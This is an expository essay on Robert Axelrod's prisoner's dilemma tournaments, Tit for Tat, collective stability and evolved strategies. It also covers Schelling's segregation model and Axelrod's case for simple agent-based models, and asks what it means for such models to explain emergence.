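# Axelrod's Evolution of Cooperation and Whether Simple Models Can Explain Emergence

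## Background: the prisoner's dilemma, agent-based models and what it means to explain emergence

Around 1980 the American political scientist Robert Axelrod asked how cooperation can arise among self-interested people when no authority compels it. Thomas Hobbes had argued in 1651 that it cannot, and that people therefore need a strong government. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) argued that cooperation can arise without one under suitable conditions, drawing on computer tournaments and simulations in which strategies played a simple game against one another. The work opened a new line of research in biology and the social sciences. It also became a leading example in a dispute about whether a model that leaves out nearly everything about a real situation can explain anything about it. The answer depends partly on how the game and the simulations work, and partly on what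 people mean by "explain".

### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Its name comes from a story in which police question two suspects separately and offer each leniency for testifying against the other. In the general version, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Axelrod used the following payoffs, in points, with the row player's payoff first.

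| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists label the four payoffs T (the temptation to defect, 5), R (the reward for mutual cooperation, 3), P (the punishment for mutual defection, 1) and S (the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector, 0). A game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. The second condition means that players can't escape the dilemma by taking turns exploiting each other. With these payoffs, taking turns would earn each player an average of 2.5 points a round, less than the 3 from steady cooperation.

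In a single round, defection earns more whatever the other player does: 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Both players can reason this way, so both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Axelrod's example is two industrial countries with trade barriers. Each does better by keeping its own barriers whatever the other does, though both would gain if both removed them.

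Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, meaning the only combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. A player who switched from mutual defection to cooperation would drop from 1 point to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who switched to defection would go from 3 points to 5. The physicists Szabó and Fáth point out in *Evolutionary games on graphs* that an equilibrium need not be good for the players as a group. A central planner could easily improve on mutual defection, but without a planner the players' own incentives would undo the improvement.

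Axelrod assumes less about the players than he appears to. They need not be selfish in the everyday sense, because the payoffs already include any concern that one player has for the other. They need not be rational either, and may act from habit, instinct or standing procedure. Axelrod even applies the game to bacteria. His assumptions about the setting are much stricter. Players cannot make binding promises, learn about each other from third parties, leave the relationship or change the payoffs. In the basic model, they also cannot talk to each other, and each knows for certain what the other did in the previous round.

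### What repetition changes

Repeating the game gives players no reason to cooperate if both know which round is the last. Both defect in that round because their choices cannot affect later rounds. Both can foresee this, so they have nothing to gain by cooperating in the round before, and they defect there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

The argument for defecting in every round of a game of known length breaks down when the players do not know which round will be the last. Axelrod uses w for the weight of the next round relative to the present one. It is less than 1 because people care less about later payoffs and because the relationship may end. If the players value all rounds equally, w is the chance that another round follows. A player who gets one point every round can then expect a total of 1 + w + w² + … = 1/(1 − w) points, which is 10 when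 w is 0.9.

Suppose the other player uses Tit for Tat, the strategy that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. With w at 0.9, a player who always cooperates gets 3 points a round, or 30 in all. A player who always defects gets 5 points once and 1 point a round from then on, or 5 + 9 = 14 in all. In general, always cooperating earns R/(1 − w) and always defecting earns T + wP/(1 − w), so with Axelrod's payoffs cooperating earns more whenever w is above one-half. A player could also alternate, defecting in one round and cooperating in the next. That earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, and always cooperating earns more only if w is above two-thirds.

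Axelrod proves that when w is large enough, no strategy, including Tit for Tat, is best against every opponent. Against an opponent who always defects, the best reply is always to defect. GRIM cooperates until its opponent defects once and then defects for ever, so the best reply to it is never to defect. No strategy can do both, because the player has to choose a first move before learning anything about the opponent.

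Repetition also leaves more than one equilibrium. Once w reaches two-thirds, neither of two Tit for Tat players can gain by changing strategy alone, but the same is true of two players who always defect, whatever the value of w. Repetition therefore makes stable cooperation possible but not certain, and something else has to determine which strategies a population ends up with.

### Evolution by payoff

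Axelrod studied this by letting the more successful strategies become more common. In each generation, every strategy plays the others in proportion to how common they are, and its share of the next generation depends on its average score. A strategy that scores twice as much as another leaves twice as many copies per member.

A population with only two strategies is enough to show the process. The scores below use Axelrod's payoffs and a w of 0.9.

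| Score earned by | Against Tit for Tat | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 30 | 9 |
| Always defect | 14 | 10 |

If the population starts evenly divided, Tit for Tat averages 19.5 points and always defect averages 12. Tit for Tat's share rises to about 62 percent in the next generation and then to 74 percent. The defectors' average also rises, to about 12.5 in the second generation, because they meet more Tit for Tat players, whom they can exploit once. But Tit for Tat's average rises faster, to about 22, because its users meet one another more often, so the defectors' share keeps shrinking. But if fewer than one player in seventeen starts with Tit for Tat, its users meet one another too rarely to make up for what they lose to defectors in the first round, and the strategy dies out.

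For animals, the copies are offspring. Axelrod suggests that the same arithmetic could describe people learning, by trying several strategies and keeping the one that works, or imitating someone who is doing better. Selection can work on people too, as when voters remove an ineffective member of Congress. These readings are looser than the biological one. Szabó and Fáth regard growth in proportion to payoff as the natural choice where payoffs directly affect reproduction, but note that social and economic applications may need other rules. The simulation cannot show whether people copy success at anything like the rate in the arithmetic.

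Axelrod also distinguishes ecological simulations, in which the set of strategies is fixed and only their shares change, from evolutionary ones, in which new strategies can appear by mutation or by recombination of old ones. The difference can change the outcome. Suppose Tit for Tat has taken over the population above, and a mutant appears that cooperates unconditionally. Among Tit for Tat players it scores 30, as they do, so its numbers can drift upward. A defector who then arrives would collect 5 points a round from each of these mutants, or 50 in all. An ecological simulation that began without the unconditional cooperator could not reveal this weakness.

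### Agent-based models and emergence

The calculation above tracks only the shares of a population, whereas an agent-based model represents each agent separately. Axelrod (2005), in *Advancing the Art of Simulation in the Social Sciences*, describes it as a simulation in which many agents interact with little or no central direction. Emergence occurs when these local interactions produce a large-scale pattern that is not specified in any agent's rules. Some theorists add that the pattern must be surprising, but Axelrod objects that one would then have to ask who is surprised. Economists can sometimes deduce the large-scale result mathematically, without a computer, especially if they assume perfectly rational agents. But when many agents adapt by trial and error, deduction is often impossible, and the researcher has to run the model to find the result.

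The standard illustration is a model of residential segregation that the American economist Thomas Schelling first ran by hand. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) placed two kinds of counters at random on a board of 208 squares, leaving about 30 percent of the squares empty. The counters represented residents who shared a modest preference that at least half of their neighbours, on the eight surrounding squares, be of their own kind. If a counter's position did not meet this condition, it moved to the nearest empty square that did. Each move could cause other counters to fail the condition, and the moves continued until every counter met it.

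At the start about half of a typical counter's neighbours were like itself. At the end of one run the figure was about four-fifths for one kind and five-sixths for the other, and the share of counters with no unlike neighbours at all had gone from about 10 percent to about 40 percent. No counter had wanted that much separation. An alternating pattern like that of a chessboard would have satisfied every one of them, but the moves did not lead there. Hegselmann (2017), in *Thomas C. Schelling and James M. Sakoda*, states the lesson this way: massive segregation does not require massively segregationist preferences. (Hegselmann also shows that the psychologist James Sakoda had built a more general checkerboard model by 1949.)

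Segregation depends a good deal on how strong the preference for similar neighbours is. When Schelling's counters needed only about a third of their neighbours to be like them, segregation was slight. In Axelrod's later summary, families move if more than a third of their neighbours *differ* from them, a rule easily confused with Schelling's one-third rule. It requires about two-thirds of the neighbours to be like them, which is stricter than Schelling's one-half, and it produces strong segregation.

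### Four meanings of "explain"

People often say that Schelling's model explains segregation and that Axelrod's explains cooperation. Such claims can mean at least four things, each of which requires different evidence. The following sections distinguish between them.

The most modest claim is that the simple assumptions are enough to produce the pattern. This is a possible explanation, which Axelrod compares to an existence proof in mathematics. One working model is sufficient, even if its assumptions are true of no one. The result still counts against Hobbes's view that cooperation cannot happen without a central authority, but it does not rule out other ways the same pattern could arise. Schelling was careful to write only that his model illustrated dynamics that "could be present" in segregation driven by individual choices.

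A more ambitious claim is that the model identifies a mechanism common to many cases. Axelrod wants agent-based models to improve our understanding of basic processes that may occur in a variety of settings. In his book, he finds the repeated prisoner's dilemma in legislatures, in trade policy and among bacteria. For the claim to hold, those settings must share the structure of the game, including the order of the payoffs and the prospect of meeting again. The result must also survive changes in the details on which the settings differ. If cooperation appeared only under one updating rule, the shared structure would be weak evidence that senators and bacteria cooperate through the same mechanism.

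An actual explanation is a claim that the mechanism did produce the pattern in a real case. Axelrod makes such a claim about the United States Senate, where members routinely help one another and expect help in return. He holds that senators' pursuit of their own interests can explain how this custom arose, without supposing that they have become more honest or generous. As evidence, he notes that turnover in Congress fell from about 40 percent every two years in the early republic to 20 percent or less, which made members much more likely to meet again. This rise in w fits the theory, but it would also fit other accounts, such as the growth of party organisation. Choosing between them would require evidence about why senators actually returned favours.

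Schelling's model shows how far a possible explanation can be from the actual one. Schelling deliberately left out organised discrimination and the separation of rich from poor, and allowed that his own subject might deserve only third place behind them. In an online notebook entry, *The Schelling Model* (2012), the statistician Cosma Shalizi calls the model beautiful and profound about how individual actions can add up to results that nobody wants, but says that it has "absolutely nothing to do with" the origins of racial segregation in America. Both judgements can be true, because a historian who showed that law and organised exclusion had created the segregated neighbourhoods would refute the model as an account of American history but not its result about the checkerboard.

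Finally, "explain" can mean that the model predicts. This is separate from identifying a mechanism, because an accurate forecast may not show why things happen, and a sound account of a mechanism may be too coarse to forecast with. Axelrod accepts that a simulation built to predict interest rates three months ahead must be as accurate as possible, and may need complicated assumptions. Simple models can be expected to predict at most the direction of a change. Schelling doubted that the percentages from his board corresponded to anything in the real world, but thought that comparisons between runs, such as the effect of making a minority smaller, might carry over. Axelrod's theory similarly implies that people who are more likely to meet again will find it easier to sustain cooperation, but it does not predict how much more they will cooperate.

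## Axelrod's tournaments and evolutionary simulations

No strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma is best against every opponent, so doing well requires knowing which strategies other people are likely to use. Axelrod found little earlier research that settled this, because laboratory subjects were usually new to the game and theorists mostly studied versions that removed the dilemma. He therefore invited people who knew the game to write programs to play it, and ran the programs against one another.

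### The first tournament

Fourteen entries came from economists, psychologists, mathematicians, political scientists and sociologists. Axelrod added Random, a program that cooperated or defected with equal probability. Each of the 15 programs played a 200-round game against every other program and against a copy of itself. Axelrod ran the whole tournament five times to reduce the influence of chance, for a total of 120,000 rounds. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two programs that always cooperated would score 600 points each in a game, and two that always defected would score 200 each.

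Tit for Tat won with an average of 504 points a game. The psychologist Anatol Rapoport had submitted it, and at four lines it was the shortest program in the tournament. The longest, at 77 lines, finished ahead of only Random. Entrants knew that every game would last 200 rounds. Backward induction from a known last round implies that a rational player would defect throughout, but no one entered a program that did so. Some programs defected near the end, but this made little difference to the scores.

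Axelrod calls a strategy "nice" if it is never the first to defect, though for this tournament he ignored defections in the last two rounds. The top eight programs were all nice, and none of the other seven was. The lowest-scoring nice program averaged 472 points, and the best of the others averaged 401. Nice programs got about 600 points a game from one another, and there were enough of them to raise one another's averages a good deal.

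The order among the nice programs depended largely on an entry that finished tenth. This program, by the psychologist Leslie Downing, estimated how often its opponent cooperated after the program had cooperated, and how often after it had defected. If the two figures were similar, it classed the opponent as unresponsive and defected. If cooperation seemed to bring cooperation in return, it cooperated. But it initially classed every opponent as unresponsive, so it defected in the first two rounds of every game, and most games with it never recovered. Tit for Tat was one of two nice programs whose replies led Downing's program back to cooperation, and scored 597 points a game against it. The other six nice programs scored between 158 and 309. Without Downing's program, Axelrod's published scores would put an entry by the psychologist Rudy Nydegger first, with an average of about 509, and Tit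 for Tat at about 498.

Forgiveness mattered because a single defection could start a long run of retaliation. The mathematician Johann Joss entered a program that played Tit for Tat, except that it defected one time in ten after its opponent cooperated. In one game against Tit for Tat, it defected without provocation in round 6, Tit for Tat retaliated in round 7, and the two programs then alternated defections. Another unprovoked defection in round 25 started a second series of retaliations, and from then on both programs defected in every round. Joss's program finished with 241 points and Tit for Tat with 236, while steady cooperation would have given them 600 each. GRIM, entered by the economist James Friedman, never forgave a defection and came seventh.

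At least three programs that no one entered would have outscored Tit for Tat. One was Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after its opponent has defected twice in a row. Axelrod had sent it to prospective entrants as a sample program, and anyone who had submitted it would have won with an average of 532 points. A version of Downing's program that started from the opposite assumption about its opponents would have averaged 542. Axelrod concluded that even experts had been too competitive for their own good and had underrated forgiveness.

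### The second tournament

The first tournament had so few programs that the result depended heavily on who had entered. Axelrod therefore held a larger one, which he reported in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). He advertised it in magazines for users of small computers and gave every entrant his analysis of the first tournament, including the programs that would have won it. He received 62 entries from six countries, and the entrants ranged from professors in eight disciplines to a ten-year-old hobbyist. Random brought the total to 63 programs.

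Entrants no longer knew how long a game would last. Each round had a 0.346 percent chance of being the last, so w was about 0.9965 and the expected median length was 200 rounds. Axelrod drew five lengths at random, from 63 to 308 rounds, and used the same five for every pair of programs. These averaged 151 rounds, so steady cooperation earned an average of 453 points a game.

The rules allowed anyone to submit Tit for Tat, but only Rapoport did. Tit for Tat narrowly won again, averaging 434.7 points to the runner-up's 433.9. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) has since reproduced the tournament.

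Most entrants had learned to submit nice programs. Of the 62 entries, 39 were nice, including all but one of the top fifteen but only one of the bottom fifteen. The correlation between niceness and score was 0.58, so niceness accounted for about a third of the variation in scores. Among the nice programs, scores depended on how they dealt with entries designed to exploit them.

One of these was Tester, which defected in the first round to test its opponent's response. If the opponent ever retaliated, Tester cooperated once as an apology and played Tit for Tat from then on. Otherwise it settled into defecting every other round. Tit for Two Tats, which would have won the first tournament, was submitted to the second by the biologist John Maynard Smith and came 24th. It never retaliated against Tester, because Tester never defected twice in a row, and it scored only about 227 points a game against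 it. Tit for Tat retaliated in the second round, which triggered Tester's switch to Tit for Tat, and scored 452.

A subtler program, Tranquilizer, cooperated for the first dozen or two rounds and then defected occasionally, more often if its opponent let the defections pass. Tranquilizer came only 27th and Tester 46th, because their defections lost them too many points against opponents that retaliated. In Axelrod's account, some entrants had learned from the first tournament to be forgiving, and others had learned to take advantage of forgiving opponents. The second group lowered the first group's scores but did not gain enough to win.

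### Why Tit for Tat won

Axelrod attributes Tit for Tat's success to a combination of four properties. It is nice, so it never starts a conflict. It is retaliatory, so a program that tries to exploit it gains nothing by continuing. It is forgiving, because it returns to cooperation as soon as its opponent does. It is also clear, so an opponent can easily recognise it and see that cooperation is the best response.

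Tit for Tat defects only after its opponent has, so it can only tie a game or lose it narrowly. It won both tournaments because it scored well with many different opponents, while more aggressive programs won individual games with low scores. Axelrod advises people in such situations, among other things, not to envy the other player's success and not to be too clever.

The tournaments support the four properties unevenly. Nice strategies generally scored high in both. The best amount of forgiveness depended on the opponents, as the results for Tit for Two Tats showed. Clarity has the weakest support, because Axelrod did not measure it and its value depends on what opponents are prepared for. Everyone in the second tournament had read that Tit for Tat won the first, and so had good reason to write a program that would cooperate with it. Axelrod allows that this may explain part of its success.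 An equally simple strategy that the entrants did not know would not have had this advantage.

Axelrod also checked whether Tit for Tat had won only because of the particular mix of entries. A program's scores against five of the entries accounted for 96 percent of the variation in average scores. He treated each of the five as representing a larger group, and counted whatever the five did not predict as a sixth group. Then he recalculated the results six times, each time making a different group five times as large. Tit for Tat won five of these hypothetical tournaments and came second in the other.

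Tit for Tat lost one variant to Robert Leyland's program, which had come 49th in the actual tournament but trailed Tit for Tat by only 50 points on average. This variant gave five times as much weight to the group represented by Jonathan Pinkley's program, one of the five representatives. Pinkley's program built a statistical model of its opponent from the game so far. Leyland's cooperated early on, which misled Pinkley's program, and then tested how much it could get away with. It scored 90 points more against Pinkley's program than Tit for Tat did. Pinkley's program originally had a weight of 0.198 in the formula that predicted average scores, so the change added four times 0.198 times 90, or about 71 points, to Leyland's average relative to Tit for Tat's. The variants show that the result survives large changes in the proportions of the submitted programs, but they don't test it against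 new ones.

### The ecological simulation

People might stop using strategies that do badly, which would change the opponents the remaining strategies meet. Axelrod simulated this process by treating the 63 programs in the second tournament as the first generation of a population, each with an equal share. He already had every program's score against every other, so he did not need to run more games. To get the next generation, he multiplied each program's share by its average score against the current mix and scaled the results to add up to one.

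The eleven lowest-ranking programs fell to half their original share of the population within five generations. By generation 50, the bottom third of the rankings had almost disappeared and most of the middle third had begun to shrink. The programs in the top third were still growing, and they increasingly played against one another.

Paul Harrington entered the only program in the top fifteen that was not nice. It was a version of Tit for Tat that defected without provocation in round 37 and then with increasing frequency, unless its opponent retaliated at once. Its share of the population grew for about 200 generations. But the programs it exploited were dying out, and without them it could not keep up with the nice programs. By the thousandth generation it was extinct too. Axelrod concludes that a strategy that succeeds by exploiting weak strategies eventually undermines its own success.

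Tit for Tat had the largest share throughout, and after 1,000 generations it was still growing faster than any other program. The simulation gives little support to Axelrod's suggestion that virtually everyone might eventually use it. Nice programs always cooperate with one another, so each earns 453 points against any other. Once the last exploiters disappear, the nice programs all score the same, and selection no longer favours one over another. The population would probably end up as a mixture of nice strategies, with Tit for Tat the most common.

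The speed of the process also depends on the scale of the payoffs. Adding ten points to every payoff would leave the order of the scores unchanged, but it would slow the process by bringing their ratios closer to one. Axelrod notes that this is the only calculation in his book that relies on more than the relative spacing of the payoffs.

### Collective stability

The simulation raises the question of what would happen if everyone came to use Tit for Tat, which Axelrod (1981) answered mathematically in *The emergence of cooperation among egoists*. (He took up the theory only after running the tournaments, an order that the game theorist Ken Binmore later criticised.) In his model, everyone in a population uses the same strategy except a single newcomer, who uses another. The newcomer's strategy *invades* if it scores more against the established strategy than the established strategy scores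 against itself. A strategy that no other can invade is *collectively stable* or, in game-theoretic terms, in Nash equilibrium with itself.

Whether Tit for Tat is collectively stable depends on only two challengers, constant defection and an alternation that begins with defection. Tit for Tat responds only to the challenger's last move. After the challenger cooperates, Tit for Tat is about to cooperate, just as at the start of the game, so whatever move was best then is best again. After the challenger defects, Tit for Tat is always about to defect, so the challenger's situation is again the same each time. A best reply can therefore repeat a pattern of at most two moves. Constant cooperation only matches Tit for Tat's own score, and an alternation that begins with cooperation cannot outscore all the other patterns, so neither needs to be considered.

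Against Tit for Tat, as before, another Tit for Tat player gets R/(1 − w) and a constant defector gets T + wP/(1 − w). Multiplying both totals by 1 − w shows that the defector does no better if R ≥ (1 − w)T + wP, which rearranges to

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The alternating challenger gets T, S, T, S and so on, which adds up to (T + wS)/(1 − w²). Because 1 − w² equals (1 − w)(1 + w), this is no better than R/(1 − w) if T + wS ≤ R(1 + w), or

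w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

Tit for Tat is collectively stable if w is at least the larger of these two fractions. With Axelrod's payoffs, the fractions are 2/4 and 2/3, so w must be at least two-thirds. The conditions that define a prisoner's dilemma guarantee that some w below 1 is large enough. The first fraction is below 1 because R exceeds P, and the second is below 1 because 2R exceeds T + S.

Axelrod shows that much of this holds for other strategies too. Any strategy that may be the first to cooperate needs a large enough w to be collectively stable. A nice strategy must also have some chance of retaliating after the other player's first defection, since a challenger could otherwise defect in that round unpunished. Axelrod sees the importance of w in customers who stop paying a manufacturer that is about to fail, and in the unofficial truces between enemy units in the trenches of the First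 World War.

Constant defection is also collectively stable, whatever the value of w, so collective stability cannot explain why a population that began with defectors would become cooperative. Nor does collective stability fully protect a Tit for Tat population. Unconditional cooperators can drift into it and open it to defectors, but they do not count as invaders under Axelrod's definition.

### How cooperation gets started

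In Axelrod's solution, the first cooperators arrive in a group and meet one another more often than they would by chance. With w at 0.9, a constant defector scores 10 points against another defector, while a Tit for Tat player scores 9 against a defector and 30 against another Tit for Tat player. A defector scores 14 against a Tit for Tat player, but Tit for Tat players are so rare at first that these meetings hardly affect the defectors' average.

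If a Tit for Tat newcomer has a proportion p of its meetings with other newcomers, its average score is 30p + 9(1 − p), or 9 + 21p. This is more than the defectors' 10 when p is above 1/21, or just under 5 percent. The newcomers therefore do better than the defectors around them if one in twenty of their meetings is with each other.

With the same payoffs, p must be greater than (1 − w)/(3 − w) for any value of w. When w is one-half, the newcomers need more than a fifth of their meetings to be with one another. With the second tournament's w, they need only about one in 580. Axelrod says one in a thousand is enough, which is slightly too low. The longer a relationship lasts, the more two cooperators gain from finding each other, while a cooperator still loses only one point by meeting a defector.

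As the newcomers multiply, they depend less on meeting one another more often than chance would produce. Once they exceed one-seventeenth of the population, random meetings are enough. Tit for Tat is also among the strategies that can invade with the smallest p, the share of newcomers' interactions that are with one another, because it cooperates with a defector only once and always cooperates with other Tit for Tat players.

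A group of defectors cannot invade established cooperators the way a group of cooperators can invade defectors. Suppose a nice strategy is established and no individual can invade it. Each member of an invading group scores a weighted average of what it gets from the established players and from other members of its group. The first amount cannot exceed R/(1 − w), because no individual can invade. The second cannot either, because no strategy can average more than R a round against a copy of itself. The group therefore does no better than the established players, however often its members meet. Axelrod compares this asymmetry to a ratchet, though it depends on w staying high.

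Axelrod uses these results to describe how cooperation can evolve in three stages. It starts in small groups whose members reciprocate, spreads among many competing strategies, and, once established, resists less cooperative ones. The proofs and simulations show that each stage is possible, but not what brought the first cooperators together in any real case. For the United States Senate, Axelrod conjectures that it may have been the boardinghouses where small groups of legislators lived in the capital's early years, or perhaps the state delegations.

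Geography might also keep cooperators together. Axelrod considers players who live on a grid, play only their neighbours and copy whichever neighbour has done best. He proves that if a strategy is collectively stable in a freely mixing population, a lone newcomer cannot invade it on the grid either.

In 1981 Axelrod and the evolutionary biologist William Hamilton applied the theory to other organisms in a *Science* article, also called *The Evolution of Cooperation*, which Axelrod revised as a chapter of his book. Biologists could already explain much of the cooperation between relatives, since an organism that helps its kin may be helping copies of its own genes. Axelrod and Hamilton argued that repeated meetings could also sustain cooperation between unrelated organisms, even those of different species. The organisms need no foresight. Bacteria, for example, respond to chemicals around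 them in ways that affect their neighbours' survival. If their descendants inherit these responses, natural selection can favour a conditional strategy as it can any other inherited trait.

Cooperation can also begin among kin. An organism surrounded by relatives may benefit from cooperating even when they do not reciprocate, and it is likely to meet others that have inherited the same tendency. Reciprocity can then extend cooperation to unrelated organisms. The article suggests applications to territory, mating and disease.

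### Evolving new strategies

People wrote all the strategies in the tournaments, and the ecological simulation only changed each strategy's share of the population. In *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1987) used a genetic algorithm to create new strategies. This search method, devised by the computer scientist John Holland, imitates sexual reproduction and natural selection.

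The method requires a way to write a strategy as a string of genes. Axelrod considered strategies that base each move on the previous three rounds. A round has four possible outcomes, so three rounds have 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, possible histories. For each history, one gene determines whether the player cooperates or defects next. A game starts with no history, so six more genes supply an imaginary one, with a move for each player in each of three rounds. Together, the 70 genes specify a complete strategy. There are 2<sup>70</sup> such strings, or about a thousand billion billion, far too many to test one by one.

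Each run began with 20 random strings. The strategies played games of 151 rounds, and their scores determined how often they mated. A strategy with an average score mated once, one that scored a standard deviation above average mated twice, and one that scored a standard deviation below did not mate. Each mating produced two offspring by crossover, which cuts the parents' strings and exchanges the pieces. If one parent has 70 genes for cooperation and the other has 70 for defection, a cut after the third gene produces one child with three genes for cooperation and 67 for defection, and another with the reverse. Mutation also changed about one gene for every two offspring.

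In the main experiment, the evolving strategies played eight programs from the second tournament rather than one another. Axelrod chose these eight because scores against them accounted for 98 percent of the variation in the tournament results. He made 40 runs of 50 generations each, and in most runs the population came to resemble Tit for Tat. The median strategy did about as well as Tit for Tat, and 95 percent of the time the evolved strategies made the move Tit for Tat would have made. Five responses appeared in the great majority of the evolved strategies.

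| What happened in the last three rounds | Evolved response | Axelrod's name for it |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated three times | Cooperate | Don't rock the boat |
| Both cooperated twice, then the opponent alone defected | Defect | Be provocable |
| The player alone defected, then the opponent alone, then both cooperated | Cooperate | Accept an apology |
| The opponent alone defected, then both cooperated twice | Cooperate | Forget |
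| Both defected three times | Defect | Accept a rut |

The starting strings were random and not based on Tit for Tat, so the result is good evidence that Tit for Tat's success did not depend on a person having thought of it. The result is weaker evidence about opponents in general, because all eight opponents came from a tournament that Tit for Tat had won.

In 11 of the 40 runs, the population's median score was at least 450, substantially better than Tit for Tat's 428. These strategies were not nice, since they defected in the first round and sometimes in the second. They used the opponent's reply to tell whether they could exploit it. They exploited one of the eight opponents but got somewhat less cooperation from two others, and they resumed cooperation with most of the rest. No entry in either tournament had managed this. Axelrod expects such strategies to do less well in other environments,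 and points out that in an ecological simulation they would gradually eliminate the opponent they depended on.

Most runs did not find these better strategies because the intermediate strategies performed worse. In a population similar to Tit for Tat, a mutant might defect in the first round but lack the other genes needed to use the opponent's reply, so it would provoke retaliation and die out. Crossover helped by combining genes from different parents. When Axelrod repeated the experiment with only one parent for each offspring, 5 runs out of 40 produced strategies much better than Tit for Tat, compared with 11 with crossover, though the difference only just reached statistical significance. If Axelrod had made only one run, he might well have concluded that reciprocity was the best that evolution could find against these opponents.

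In another ten runs the evolving strategies played one another, so the opponents changed along with the population. Cooperation fell at first because few of the initial random strategies responded to what their opponents did, and defecting scores best against an unresponsive opponent. After ten or twenty generations the trend typically reversed. Some strategies had begun to reciprocate, and they did well with one another without letting defectors exploit them for long. As these strategies spread, average scores rose.

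A few reciprocators could turn the population toward cooperation partly because it was so small. Suppose that two of the 20 players use Tit for Tat and the other 18 always defect. Over 151 rounds, each Tit for Tat player scores 453 against the other and 150 against each defector, an average of about 166. The defectors average about 151. In a population this small, two reciprocators meet often enough by chance that Axelrod did not have to bring them together.

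## The case for simple assumptions

Axelrod's models leave out almost everything that distinguishes a senator from a bacterium. He defended this simplicity in an essay on simulation, published in 1997 and revised in 2003 and 2005. Modellers know his advice by the army slogan he borrowed, "keep it simple, stupid", or KISS. His argument depends on what a simulation is for, and he meant it to apply only to some simulations.

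### A third way of doing science

Axelrod calls simulation a third way of doing science, beside induction and deduction. Induction finds patterns in data, such as the answers to an opinion survey. Deduction begins with axioms and proves what follows from them, as game theorists do when they derive the equilibria of a game between rational players. A simulation also begins with explicit assumptions, but it produces data instead of theorems, and the researcher has to look for patterns in the data. Axelrod knew all the rules of his tournaments and could read every program, but he had to analyse the scores to learn that nice programs did better.

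A simulation's data come from its assumptions, so they cannot show whether those assumptions describe anything real. Axelrod therefore describes simulations as thought experiments meant to aid intuition.

Axelrod turns to simulation because he doubts that people are fully rational. In his view, social scientists assume rational agents mainly because doing so often lets them deduce results, not because they find the assumption realistic. Without it, a researcher often has no proof to explain why a result occurred, and keeping the other assumptions simple partly makes up for that.

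Axelrod lists seven purposes that a simulation can serve.

| Purpose | One of Axelrod's examples |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Forecasting interest rates |
| Performing a task | Medical diagnosis by computer |
| Training | Flight simulators for pilots |
| Entertainment | Simulations of imaginary worlds |
| Education | SimCity, a game in which players change a city's taxes and zoning |
| Proof | Conway's Game of Life, in which very simple rules produce extremely complex behaviour |
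| Discovery | Schelling's model of segregation |

Axelrod thinks simulation is valuable to science mainly for prediction, proof and discovery. By proof he means an existence proof, which provides a possible explanation. Discovery means finding new relationships and principles, and he considers it at least as important as the other two. Physicists can simulate the motion of planets accurately, but even highly complicated models of workers or armies are rarely completely accurate, whereas very simple ones have revealed important principles. The comparison is a little unfair to complicated models, which can be useful without being completely accurate.

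### Why the assumptions should be simple

In *The Complexity of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1997) defends KISS on the grounds that both the researcher and the audience have limited cognitive ability. They learn little from a surprising simulation result unless they can find out which assumptions caused it. If a model has three assumptions that could each take two forms, a researcher can run all eight combinations. With ten such assumptions there are 1,024 combinations, and few readers could keep track of what each assumption contributed.

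A surprising result may also come from a programming error. Axelrod once spent several weeks finding out whether a result in his model of how culture spreads was a real consequence of the model or a bug. He says checking a program often takes much more work than writing it.

Other researchers are more likely to catch such errors if they can rebuild the model. When Axelrod and three colleagues tried to replicate eight published models, they found ambiguities, gaps and errors in the descriptions. In one case they took about four months to trace the problem to a mismatch between the published description and the program. A model with fewer assumptions has fewer places for such mistakes, but simplicity does not prevent them all. Some of the discrepancies arose because computers gave different results when testing whether 9/3 equals 2 + 1.

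The last step in the argument is that a process stripped of local detail may occur in many places, so someone who understands it in one may recognise it in another. Axelrod took up the prisoner's dilemma because he wanted to promote cooperation between East and West in the Cold War. He did not foresee that biologists would use it to study stickleback fish, or that a colleague would tell him she had used Tit for Tat to get a better divorce settlement. Axelrod attributes this range of uses to the model's simplicity, since it represents neither situation in detail. The colleague's story shows that the model can give useful advice, but it is weak evidence that reciprocity arises by itself, because she had read his book and chose the strategy deliberately.

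*Agent-Based Modeling as a Bridge Between Disciplines* (Axelrod, 2006) describes a model of alliances that provides better evidence. Axelrod and the political scientist Scott Bennett assigned each of the seventeen European countries that became involved in the Second World War to one of two sides. The countries then took turns, and each switched sides if this reduced its "stress", which came from being allied with countries that repelled it or separated from countries that attracted it. Larger countries counted for more. They estimated attraction and repulsion from five factors, including shared religion and border disputes. The model ended in one of only two alignments from all 65,536 possible ways to divide the countries into two sides. One of these alignments matched the actual sides except for Portugal.

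The model reminded two economists who heard about it of a dispute in their own field, in which eight computer companies had formed two coalitions to promote rival versions of the UNIX operating system. With new measures of size and attraction, the same model predicted the coalitions. The rule for switching sides worked for both countries and companies, but somebody who knew each case well had to supply the measures.

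Axelrod wants complexity to be "in the simulated results, not in the assumptions of the model", though he does not claim that the social world is simple. The review *Simple or complicated agent-based models?* uses "complexity" to describe a model's behaviour and "complicatedness" to describe its structure.

### Where the argument applies

Axelrod limits the argument to models meant to deepen understanding of a fundamental process. It does not cover forecasts, or simulators used to train supertanker crews or develop tactics for a new fighter aircraft. He writes that models for these purposes need to be accurate but don't have to be simple.

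People who summarize KISS often drop this condition and treat the slogan as a rule for agent-based models in general. Axelrod's wording may have contributed to this. In *The Complexity of Cooperation*, he writes that agent-based modelling "does not aim" to represent a particular case accurately, which suggests that no such model does. In the essay he writes "does not necessarily aim", which allows for models that do. Axelrod also published a version in the journal *Complexity* that makes much the same case for simplicity without using the slogan.

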